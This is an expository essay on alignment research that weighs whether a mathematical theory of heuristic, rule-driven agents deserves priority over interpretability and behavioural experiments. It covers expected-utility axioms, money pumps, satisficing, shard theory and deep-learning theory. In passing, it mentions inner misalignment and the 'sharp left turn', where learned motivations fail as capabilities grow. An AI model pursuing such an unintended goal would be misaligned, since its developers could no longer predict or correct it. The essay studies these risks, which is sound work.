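# Whether a Mathematical Theory of Heuristic Agents Should Be a Priority for AI Alignment

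## Heuristic agents and what a theory of them would be for

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make capable AI systems do what their makers want. It is hard partly because developers train these systems instead of writing down how they should choose. They adjust a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and then have to find out how the resulting system chooses. An agent whose way of choosing comes from training is called a learned agent.

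Economists and philosophers have spent most of a century developing a thorough mathematical theory of expected-utility maximizers, agents that always pick the action with the highest probability-weighted utility under one fixed utility function. Many learned agents look more like heuristic agents, whose choices come from many limited rules, each active in some situations. Nobody has a comparable theory of heuristic agents. Some alignment researchers would like to build one, while others would rather examine trained systems directly.

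### The expected-utility maximizer

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. To value an uncertain option, or lottery, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(L) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example about holidays to show how a person's attitude to gambles reveals her utilities, which measure how strong her preferences are. She prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff at which she likes a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

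Why should anyone's preferences fit this mold? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered with four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (No outcome is so terrible that the agent refuses even the tiniest chance of it. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 bill accept a very small chance of death.)
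- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so u and au + b (with a positive) represent the same preferences.

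The result describes only behavior: an agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, whatever goes on inside it. The axioms put no limit on what the agent might value, but they do rule out some patterns of choice. In a version of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble on 100 numbered tickets that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many choose the certain money. Removing the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets leaves a choice between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Because the change is identical for both options, the Independence axiom forbids the switch, and no utility function over the dollar prizes fits both choices.

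An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent enough for one utility function to describe them all. The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent agents lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again and $3 less. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses an example that dates from 1955, about a professor with three job contracts and a dean who charges $20 a trade, or $60 a cycle.

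This simple version fails if the agent knows all three offers in advance, as Gustafsson concedes. The agent can then reason backward and see that once it holds B it will pay to return to A, so trading C for B means ending up with A and $3 less. It prefers C to that, so it stops at C, having paid $1 for something it prefers to what it started with. Gustafsson argues that other sequences of offers exploit even agents with foresight, and he defends Completeness, Transitivity and Independence this way. For Continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

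Researchers dispute whether pressures like this turn capable AI systems into maximizers. A more basic difficulty is that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation, which Levine (2026) counts as a serious drawback in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians to the field. The agent has to update its beliefs exactly and then search an exponentially growing space of possible futures, which no physical system can do in a complicated world.

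### Heuristic agents

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon raised the same objection to the classical model of human choice. That model requires a definite value for every outcome, a complete ranking of those values and, usually, a probability for each outcome. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that anyone performs these computations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed a model that requires less computation.

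In Simon's example, a person selling a house receives offers one at a time, decides on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. This is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. The threshold for good enough is the aspiration level, which Simon expected to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Satisficing can require far less search than finding the best option. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight for each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. When he tried looking for a clearly winning position rather than the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

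Bounded rationality, the study of good decision-making under limits on information, time and computation, grew out of this work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the term for a wide range of accounts, some of how people decide and some of how they should. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's idea to current AI agents, which also have to settle for a course of action that looks adequate given what they know and can compute. Foster conceptually divides such agents into goals, memory, a plan generator and an interface to the world, and leaves a rigorous formal model for future research.

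The idea also has a source inside alignment research, the shard theory that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, explains the theory using friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center activates, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This builds up a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and not in others. According to the theory, human values are made of shards. The podcast AXRP (2023) advertised an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly optimize one coherent utility function or turn out to be a "mishmash of contextually activated desires".

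*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay from a training program for alignment researchers, restates the idea for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned reward. A shard is roughly a set of computations that helped steer toward reward in the past and that similar situations activate again. These computations can persist after they stop earning reward. If someone replaces the reward with one that is always zero, some training algorithms leave the agent's policy unchanged, so it keeps acting as before without reward. Similarly, a person who has learned to enjoy the sight of apples, which at first leads to many apples, may later come to value art, and the two desires may combine into buying paintings of apples. The essay calls shard theory a good description of what reinforcement learning produces, but criticizes it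 for yielding too few concrete, formal predictions about trained agents. It also reports that Turner himself thinks the word "theory" may have been a mistake.

"Heuristic agent" can cover both Simon's seller, who follows one deliberately chosen rule, and the agents shard theory describes, which have many rules that training produced without anyone choosing them. The seller is the smallest case. A theory of heuristic agents would consist of definitions and theorems from which one could work out how such an agent behaves (including when two of its rules conflict), how further training changes it, and what it does in situations that training never covered.

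### One choice, two descriptions

The two kinds of agent can be hard to tell apart. Suppose three offers arrive in order, worth 3, 7 and 9, and each look after the first reduces the agent's payoff by 3. An agent with the rule "take the first offer above 6" turns down the 3 and takes the 7.

If the cost of looking doesn't matter, this agent is not a maximizer, because a maximizer would have waited for the 9. But with the costs subtracted, the offers are worth 3, 7 − 3 = 4 and 9 − 6 = 3, so 7 was the best choice in hindsight. A maximizer that knew all three offers beforehand would also have taken the 7, and an observer who saw only this choice could not tell which kind of agent made it.

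Changing the cost of looking pulls the two apart:

| Cost of each later look | Net value of the three offers | A maximizer that knows the offers takes | The rule takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 7, 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 3, 2, −1 | 3 | 7 |

The overlap in the middle row reflects a real similarity between optimizing and heuristic sellers. In an appendix to his paper, Simon showed that an optimizing house seller also sets an acceptance price each day and takes the best offer above it. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by holding out, and one can calculate the whole series by working back from the last day. But the calculation requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that knowledge starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts. Both sellers use a threshold, but their thresholds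 move differently when circumstances change.

Someone who already knows the choices can always find a utility function that makes the maximizer description fit them. If any offer above 6 has utility 1, everything else has utility 0, and ties go to the earliest offer, then the rule maximizes utility in every row of the table. Simon's own model of satisficing uses a payoff function much like this one. But because the function was chosen to fit known choices, the description predicts nothing until its defender commits to that function and applies it to a new case. Levine mentions a more general problem, which is that without further assumptions, the same behavior is consistent with many different combinations of goals and beliefs. So either description has to be tested on how well it predicts behavior in situations that weren't used to fit it.

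Two other lines of research study the same agents and compete with theory for people and money. Interpretability explains a trained network's behavior by studying its internal activity. For the toy agent above, that would mean finding the 6 inside it. Behavioral experiments infer a system's dispositions from what it does in chosen situations, which here means varying the cost of looking and recording what the agent takes. Neither requires a theory of agency. Levine's example is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the system still succeeds about half the time. Researchers can track that number from model to model without defining a goal or a belief. But they cannot derive from the measurements alone how an agent will act under conditions they did not test.

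### Four purposes for a theory of agents

People want a theory of agents for different reasons. The clearest classification of these reasons comes from a dispute over highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the search for a complete, principled account of reasoning and decision-making that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) championed. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) observed that both defenders and critics were often unclear about what the research was supposed to achieve, and they distinguished four arguments for it.

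The modest claim for this research is incidental utility, meaning that it teaches something relevant to safety. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps people understand failures that would come from flawed decision procedures in AI systems, but did not compare its value with that of other research. Dai has also worried that such work could advance AI capabilities and do net harm, and gave this as a reason for personally stopping.

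The deconfusion case for a theory is that people do not yet understand what agents, reasoning and counterfactuals are, much as they once did not understand infinity or electromagnetism. MIRI researchers compared aligning advanced AI without this understanding to planning a flight to the Moon without calculus. On this view, the work can succeed even if it produces only a rough theory, or none, as long as it leaves people much less confused. Critics reply that safety research on machine learning also reduces confusion, possibly faster. Some add that a rough theory is too far removed from real systems to be useful.

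The remaining two cases need more than a rough theory. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it can support two or more further levels of abstraction, and imprecise if it can support at most one. Their example is the effort to derive macroeconomics from microeconomics, which starts with individual preferences and builds up through trade and general equilibrium to inflation and recessions. The theory of individual preferences was precise to the extent that this effort succeeded.

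Precise specification means having a theory exact enough for people to build an advanced agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, expected this to become possible at some point. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that theories of rationality will ever be precise enough. Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy objected that AIXI and Solomonoff induction, exact mathematical ideals of an agent and of a predictor, already exist but do not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

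Prediction means using a theory to work out roughly what an arbitrary agent will do, including one produced by opaque training. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for HRAD on this ground, although some critics seemed to assume that MIRI researchers did. The alignment researcher John Wentworth does pursue this goal. He compares such a theory to statistical mechanics. Quantum mechanics in principle determines how a gas behaves, but in practice nobody could predict much of interest about the gas without the higher-level theory.

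Predicting agents in general requires a broader theory than building one agent that people understand. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the AI system x will act. To build an understood agent, they need a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system, and they may choose the design to suit the theory. Predicting agents in general requires P(x) to hold for every x, whatever anyone builds and whatever method they use.

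A literal "for all" is too much to ask for. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, shows that no procedure can correctly answer, for every possible program, even one nontrivial question about what the program computes. Alignment researchers only need to cover the systems that developers actually produce, so the useful claim is something like "for all x that come out of this kind of training".

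### Which purposes need a theory of heuristic agents

Prediction, in that restricted form, is the purpose that most clearly does. If learned agents are mostly heuristic agents, a theory of ideal maximizers will predict their behavior only where the two kinds of agent happen to act alike, as they did when each look cost 3. Levine writes that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from the way it was trained "would be an important advance in AI safety". For a heuristic agent, one would instead try to predict which rules it has and when each becomes active.

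Precise specification can do without a theory of heuristic agents, because builders who are free to choose a design can choose one that existing theory covers. That design might be close to an ideal maximizer. But the companies training neural networks may never adopt it. Rice and Manheim find this worry implicit in Dewey's criticism: if advanced AI arrives by another route before the theory behind the design is ready, that theory is irrelevant.

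Deconfusion gives mixed support for a theory of heuristic agents. Understanding what it would mean for a trained network to have a goal requires concepts that fit heuristic agents, since concepts made for maximizers may not apply. But rough concepts might be enough for that, and a puzzle about counterfactuals may not involve heuristics at all. Almost any competent research on agents would have some incidental utility.

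### What makes research a priority

Research has some value if the world is better off for having it, but it is a worthwhile priority only if the next researcher or dollar does more good there than in any other available use. Suppose one more theorist has a 2 percent chance of reaching a result worth 100 units of benefit, while one more experimenter is sure to produce something worth 3. The theorist's work has value, with an expected benefit of 2, but the experimenter is the better hire. If the theorist's chance were 4 percent, the theorist would be the better hire. A field that has achieved a great deal may also be a poor place for one more person, because the people already in it have taken the best problems.

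Rice and Manheim apply this distinction to their own list. Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend, but it doesn't help in allocating resources because it doesn't compare HRAD with other research. The other three cases make extreme claims about priority, namely that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research and that nobody can align AI systems smarter than humans without it. Rice and Manheim reduce the debate to three conditions. For HRAD to be promising, AI safety has to matter, safety research on machine learning has to be unlikely to succeed, and at least one of deconfusion, precise specification and prediction has to work out. The second condition concerns only the alternative to HRAD, so even a good argument that a theory of agents would be useful has no bearing on it.

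A claim about where the next researcher should work is weaker than this formula and easier to justify. Theory can be the better use of one more person even if interpretability and behavioral experiments succeed, as long as they already have plenty of people and theory has tractable problems nobody is working on. Rice and Manheim also report wide agreement, among people on different sides, that safety research should include several approaches. That doesn't settle how many people should work on theory, since a field with one theorist in fifty researchers and a field with one in three would both qualify.

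## Arguments over whether trained agents can have a clean theory

Hiring another theorist is worthwhile only if the open problems are the kind theory can solve. The basic doubt about a theory of heuristic agents is whether trained agents can have a clean theory, meaning one that makes few assumptions and predicts precisely enough for people to build further results on it. Newton's mechanics is clean in this sense, while explanations of why the Industrial Revolution started in England are not, though some may well be correct. Much of the debate consists of analogies with other sciences, which can make a clean theory of agents seem more or less likely but can't establish that one exists. The successes of deep-learning theory are better evidence, though mostly about a different question.

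### The case that good reasoning is messy

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, thinks good reasoning is messy. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, summarized this view in 2017. In Christiano's model of the mind, reflexes drive behavior, and they produce conscious deliberation and take it as input. If this model is right, a theory of ideal deliberation describes a rather unrepresentative part of how a mind works.

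Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, named the opposite attitude "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute. Realists think that "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Nobody can write a simple equation for the evolutionary fitness of a particular organism in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the whole body, the genes and the environment. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, since human and animal brains are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to them that engineers have built. He was mainly explaining an intuition and didn't claim to have proved it.

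In later discussion, Ngo put the doubt more sharply by comparing perfect rationality to "perfect fitness". Perfect fitness makes little sense even to someone who knows evolutionary theory, since it is unclear whether the perfect organism would live forever or have infinitely many young. Perfect rationality might make just as little sense. If so, Ngo argued, starting from an ideal agent and adding realistic limits is unlikely to work, and researchers should start from minds that exist. People who want a theory of heuristic agents can accept this argument, since their theory would start from agents with many limited rules and need not mention a perfect agent.

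Abram Demski accepted the comparison with fitness but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Biologists are much better off for having a theory of evolution, and Demski thought a theory of similar standing might exist for rational agency. Parts of evolutionary theory are in fact quite clean. The Price equation gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next. If offspring have exactly the traits of their parents, it is:

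change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

Suppose half the animals in a population have some trait. Animals with the trait leave three young each, and the others leave one. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance between fitness and the trait is 0.5, so the share of animals with the trait rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from one half to three quarters. The equation takes the numbers of young as inputs without explaining why the trait helps, and it holds exactly however messy the causes of those numbers are.

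Something similar could be true of heuristic agents. An agent's rules might be as hard to list as an organism's traits, but training might strengthen and weaken them according to a simple law that takes their past success as an input. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, made the related point that a theory of minds in general can be simpler than a description of any one brain. A theory of planets, for example, can be fairly simple because it only has to cover which coastlines are possible, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa.

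Ngo replied that people want to build better birds. One can learn from an abstract theory of evolution that species evolve faster when predators are around. The equivalent for minds might be that agents achieve less when other agents oppose them, which is true but of little use for safety. This seems like a serious problem for predicting how trained agents will behave. Developers want to know what a particular network will do when it gets access to a bank account, and a theory that covers all possible minds equally doesn't help them much with that.

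Another critic pointed out that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. More complicated methods take about n^2.8 steps, and far more complicated ones take about n^2.4. Learned reasoning could be similar, with every gain in skill adding complexity. Kosoy answered that mathematicians might still prove how fast the best possible method is, or that methods keep improving and getting longer without end. Either result would be a clean theory of how performance depends on resources, though it wouldn't explain how any particular method works.

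### How much can people build on an imprecise theory?

Rice and Manheim took their distinction between precise and imprecise theories from Rohin Shah, whose argument starts with how people build complicated things. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume the result is the sum and ignore the machine code. Because that assumption almost never fails, other people can build libraries on it, and applications on those libraries. If an abstraction sometimes fails, everyone working in the layers above it has to keep the failures in mind.

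Shah argued, with weak confidence, that an imprecise theory can be applied only about one level above itself. The advice not to overuse antibiotics is one level above the theory of evolution, since it follows from the fact that bacteria evolve and resistant ones will spread. Shah placed advanced AI at least two levels above a theory of rationality, because the theory would first have to change how people do machine learning.

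Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, replied that people have built governments on theories of liberty and companies on theories of management, though none of these theories is exact. Filan also thought that engineers can cope with errors of a known size. Computers work even when some transistors fail, because their designers allowed for it. But this approach only works if theorists can say how wrong their theory may be. Shah doubted that they could, since theories of how neural networks generalize gave no bounds tight enough to be useful outside special cases.

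Demski thought confidence could come from an argument with a few assumptions, each very likely to hold. In computer security, a good argument that a system is safe takes this form and rarely includes an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system that people actually build, and nobody can be confident that an assumption about idealized agents holds for a neural network. That is a good objection to a theory of ideal agents, but a theory of heuristic agents would be about trained networks from the start, so it would be one level closer to the systems that matter and could be less precise.

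Wentworth wants a theory that predicts agents in general, and he expects that problem to be solvable. He thinks this kind of research could be the top priority in AI safety even if the problem isn't solvable.

People differ on how much the answer would affect their views on research. Filan expected a theory of bounded rationality about as neat as electromagnetism, and said that losing this belief would mean taking more interest in empirical work on deep learning. Demski suspected that giving up realism would change little, because the confusion about agency would remain and safety work seemed fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. Ngo has since moved toward realism. Commenting on *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), a defense of mathematical research on agents, Ngo reported a view very close to the realism of the 2018 argument and a desire to treat even sociology and ethics much more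 like physics. This change of mind suggests that the original intuition was less secure than its popularity implied, though it is not evidence about trained networks.

### Whether heuristic agents last

Even if a clean theory of heuristic agents is possible, it could be of limited use. If such agents turn into expected-utility maximizers as they become more capable, the theory won't describe the most dangerous systems. The usual argument that they will is that incoherent agents lose money to anyone who offers them the right trades, and developers and competitors weed out agents that lose, so the agents that remain should be coherent.

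Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, splits this argument into three premises and rejects each of them:

- Agents that violate the axioms of expected-utility theory are exploitable, which means that some series of trades would leave them with a guaranteed loss.
- AI systems as capable as humans will not be exploitable.
- Knowing that an AI system acts like a maximizer helps people predict what it will do.

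The problem with the claim about the axioms is Continuity, for which Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates Continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1 percent chance, a 0.1 percent chance and so on without end. This may be odd, but the agent gets something for each penny. This gap in the argument does limited damage. Bales notes that theorists could keep Continuity as a simplifying assumption, or use formal models that do without it.

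A more important question is whether pressure for competence removes exploitable preferences. On a company board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. By majority vote, the board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are perfectly consistent. Companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards still vote, presumably because the weakness does them little harm or voting has other benefits. An exploitable preference does no harm until someone knows about it and is willing and able to exploit it. A swindler can also exploit a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market.

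Making a system coherent also takes effort that developers could spend on improving it in other ways, and exact maximization is out of reach anyway. Bales adds a case in which an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A trains its own successor. The system could make the successor's preferences consistent by having it prefer A to C instead. But then the successor would pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the original system's preferences. So an incoherent agent doesn't automatically have a reason to make its successors coherent.

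The premise about prediction fails because some utility function can be found to fit almost any behavior, which is also why the maximizer description so easily fitted the rule "take the first offer above 6". An agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back appears to be caught in a money pump, but it may simply like different foods at different times. To predict what AI systems will do, people would first have to learn which utility functions those systems are likely to have.

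Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation still gives AI systems some reason to behave more like maximizers, mostly in situations they often meet, and above all where somebody is likely to take advantage of them. His arguments are about plausibility. He did not measure the benefits and drawbacks in any trained system, and the pressure could be stronger than he suggests. But if he is roughly right, capable agents will be coherent in some situations and not in others. For example, traders might never manage to pump an AI system for money in ordinary markets, but the system might fall back on conflicting rules in a market unlike any it has seen. A theory of maximizers would cover the situations where agents are coherent, and alignment researchers are at least as worried about the others.

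Shard theorists partly accept the convergence argument. They agree that an agent made of shards may act more coherently as it becomes more capable, but they expect its shards to shape what it ends up valuing. Ngo objects that shard theory doesn't explain how rational agents emerge from shards.

This convergence argument is a good reason to develop more theory of heuristic agents, including how they become maximizers, rather than to skip them. Suppose the agent that accepts the first offer above 6 becomes a maximizer. It might come to value money minus the cost of looking, or it might come to value having an offer above 6. Both versions make the same choice when each later look costs 3, so the agent's record in such cases doesn't settle which one it will become. Even if every capable agent ends up as a maximizer, people will need to know which utility function it ends up with, and that presumably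 depends on the rules it had before.

### How much to assume about future systems

The AI systems that worry alignment researchers most don't exist yet, so any theory of them has to make assumptions about what they will be like. Each further assumption makes results easier to get but easier to invalidate.

Researchers who assume that future systems will be much like current language models can get answers from experiments right away, but those answers may not hold for the next kind of system. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that they will fail suddenly, at a "sharp left turn" where AI systems gain abilities fast and the shallow motivations that made weaker systems behave well stop working. People who fear this try to assume much less about future systems. Much early agent-foundations work assumed only that a future AI system would maximize expected utility for some goal, and later work dropped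 even the assumption of perfect maximization. Results this general would hold through almost any change in technology, but it is very hard to work out how to align a system while assuming almost nothing about how it works.

A compromise is to assume that future systems will be neural networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its error. This may be a safer assumption than a utility function, because researchers disagree a good deal about whether future AI systems will behave like maximizers, and less about whether they will be neural networks. The assumption also lets researchers study inner misalignment, where a network learns a different goal from the one its developers trained it toward. That problem comes from a particular way of building agents, so a general theory of agents is unlikely to help much with it.

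A 2023 hypothesis by Eric Michaud and colleagues illustrates what the extra assumption makes possible. They proposed that networks learn separate small computations, or "quanta", starting with the most useful. Suppose the k-th quantum reduces the network's error by an amount proportional to k^−(α+1). After the network has learned the first n quanta, the remaining error is the sum of the reductions that all the later quanta would bring, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. The error therefore falls smoothly as a power of n, even though the network learns each quantum all at once.

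If the hypothesis is right, a sharp left turn late in training is less likely, because a small "core of intelligence" that helps with almost everything would be among the first things a network learned. Other researchers dispute the conclusions, but they can settle the matter by studying existing networks.

Defenders of agent foundations reply that an aligned neural network might one day write a successor that is a hand-coded search program, or train one by a method nobody has thought of yet. The successor would also have to preserve human values, and facts about gradient descent won't help ensure this. How much this matters depends on whether people can align the first very capable networks without a more general theory. If they can, those networks can help with whatever comes next, but otherwise research specific to gradient descent won't be enough even for the first networks.

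A theory of heuristic agents could cover any system with many context-dependent rules, or only systems whose rules are produced by gradient descent. The narrower theory would be easier to test.

### What deep-learning theory has achieved

The best case that theory works at this intermediate level comes from Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They call the emerging theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the mechanics of physics. It is a theory of how training changes a network. It aims at accurate predictions of coarse averages more than at guarantees for the worst case. They offer five lines of evidence that it is on its way:

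- *Solvable cases.* If theorists remove the nonlinear steps from a network, what remains is a product of matrices, and under some starting conditions they can solve its training exactly. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.
- *Informative limits.* Networks often become simpler to analyze as their width, the number of neurons in a layer, goes to infinity. Depending on how the starting weights shrink with width, the network either keeps its internal features almost fixed or learns new ones.
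- *Simple empirical laws.* Under plain gradient descent with step size η, the steepest curvature of the error surface typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it. In a simple valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the steps start to overshoot by more and more once λ passes 2/η.
- *Settings that theorists can disentangle.* They can work out how choices such as the step size should change with the size of the network.
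- *Universal behavior.* Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Different networks also seem to form similar internal representations, although how similar depends on the measure.

Scaling laws are the best-known of the empirical laws. Within a family of architectures, a network's test loss (its average error on data it didn't train on) falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. For computation C, the test loss is L ≈ a × C^−α, where a and α are constants. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so developers can train a few small models and extend the line to estimate how well a much larger one will do. If α were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation.

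Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law, as Simon and colleagues concede, and no theory can reliably predict the exponent for realistic networks. The laws are like Kepler's description of planetary motion before Newton explained it. They also describe only the loss, which is a single average, and a developer can know a future model's loss without knowing what goals, if any, the model will have.

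Learning-rate transfer is closer to a full success, because it came out of a mathematical analysis. The learning rate is the step size η. If it is too small, training crawls, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. Finding the best value for a huge network by trial and error would mean training the huge network many times. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

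and asked which exponents keep training well-behaved as the width goes to infinity. Apart from scalings under which training explodes or does nothing, they found two kinds of behavior. Either the network's features stay frozen, or they evolve during training. Useful networks generally have to learn features, so the analysis points to the scaling that lets them do so.

Yang's team tested this on transformers, the architecture behind language models. As the networks got wider, the best learning rate fell with the standard scaling but stayed almost constant with the new one. Developers can therefore tune a small model and use the same setting for a large one. The mathematics concerns infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

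This comes close to a clean theory, with few assumptions, a precise prediction and a practical method based on it. It refutes the strongest form of the messiness argument, the claim that trained networks are too complicated for mathematics, because some quantity in a network with billions of messy weights can still follow a simple law.

Some skeptics say that people have looked for a theory for decades and would have found one by now. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep learning is recent, that many more researchers now work on it, and that the major sciences usually took decades to develop. Other skeptics say that theorists understand only toy systems. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of large language models will take a long time, but they say local theories, such as those of learning-rate scaling, are already useful. Still others think that data needs a theory more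 than networks do, and Simon and colleagues answer that both theories are necessary.

They also address the worry that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They expect breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, but that forecast could easily be wrong. Their stronger answer is that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can read, whether a person or an AI finds it.

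The skeptical argument most relevant to a theory of heuristic agents is that a model's high-level behavior is what matters, and that theories of weights and gradients are too low-level to explain it. Simon and colleagues mostly agree. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They write that learning mechanics is "the farthest from model psychology".

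A theory of heuristic agents would describe them at the level of psychology, so the success of learning mechanics doesn't show that agency has a clean theory. Physicists have had precise mechanics for more than three centuries, and human psychology is still not a precise science. Simon and colleagues also warn that most large-scale statistics of a network obey no simple law, and that functions with human meaning resist mathematical description. Nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats in a photograph, which is why people train networks to do it. A rule like "don't embarrass the user" looks at least as hard to write down. Perhaps theorists can describe how such rules compete without describing their content, as biologists do with fitness, but learning mechanics doesn't yet do this.

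### The comparison with computability theory

Altair, who works on agent foundations, cites a different precedent, the theory of computation. Computation is the same thing whatever a computer is made of. Once Alan Turing had a good definition of it, in 1936, he could prove what computers can and cannot do without running any experiments. Altair hopes for something similar with agents. On this view, researchers have enough data from the agents they have seen in their lives but don't yet understand what they have seen. Altair finds it hard to think of relevant experiments for the field to run, because powerful agents don't exist yet and current AI models don't display the phenomenon in question.

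Kosoy makes a more modest version of the comparison. A programmer who learns that a problem takes exponential time knows that only small or special cases are feasible, even though the problem remains unsolved. AI engineers could similarly learn from a theory of agents what kinds of safety guarantee they can hope for.

The history of computability theory supports Altair's case less than it first appears to. Altair described Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better computers. A commenter objected that Turing was working on a pure mathematics problem, whether a mechanical procedure could decide which logical formulas are provable, and that his result only happened to be useful to others later. Altair wasn't very confident of the original account. If the commenter is right, theorists found something useful while looking for something else, which is encouraging but hard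 to plan research around.

In the same discussion, a harsher critic suspected that computation is an exception, and that people forget the many other intuitive ideas that mathematicians failed to capture so neatly. Someone else pointed out that much of physics and information theory began with thought experiments, and that most experiments lead nowhere either. The critic answered that those ideas survived because scientists later tested them hard.

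Agency might also resemble the subjects of complex-systems research, where measurement often comes before theory. Biologists observed that an animal's metabolic rate grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its mass, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived this from the way blood vessels and similar networks branch. If agency is like that, experimenters will have to find regularities before theorists can explain them.

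The most damaging criticism is that agent foundations has not connected its idealized models to real systems. One commenter compared the field to string theory, whose distinctive predictions concern energies far beyond any experiment. A harsher critic asked why a theory that doesn't help us understand humans or current AI models should apply to the first dangerous AI systems. That question is hard to answer, since those systems will probably resemble current models more than any ideal agent.

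Altair said the aim was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, not a description of idealized superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the field doesn't care about reality. But Altair acknowledged that more than three years of work had not produced a theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to test against real systems, and expected that it might take a few more years.

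The closest link anyone in the discussion offered between mathematical theory and trained networks concerns prediction. A researcher had reasoned from Solomonoff induction, the mathematical ideal of a predictor, that language models should be reasonably good at predicting sequences from its universal distribution, which favors the outputs of short programs, without any extra training. Apparently they are. The researcher called the evidence very loose, and nobody in the discussion had a comparable result about how a trained agent chooses when two of its rules conflict.

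## Theorems about agents that fall short of ideal rationality

Quite a few theorems cover agents that aren't ideal maximizers, but none yet predicts which rule a trained agent will follow when two of its rules conflict. Some describe the best agent a limited computer can run. Others let an observer work out facts about an agent from its competence alone. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sets a demanding standard for this kind of work: a predictive theory of bounded rationality would make it unnecessary to run any machine-learning experiment whose outcome it already predicts. None of the results below comes close to that standard, though one covers learned agents of almost any design.

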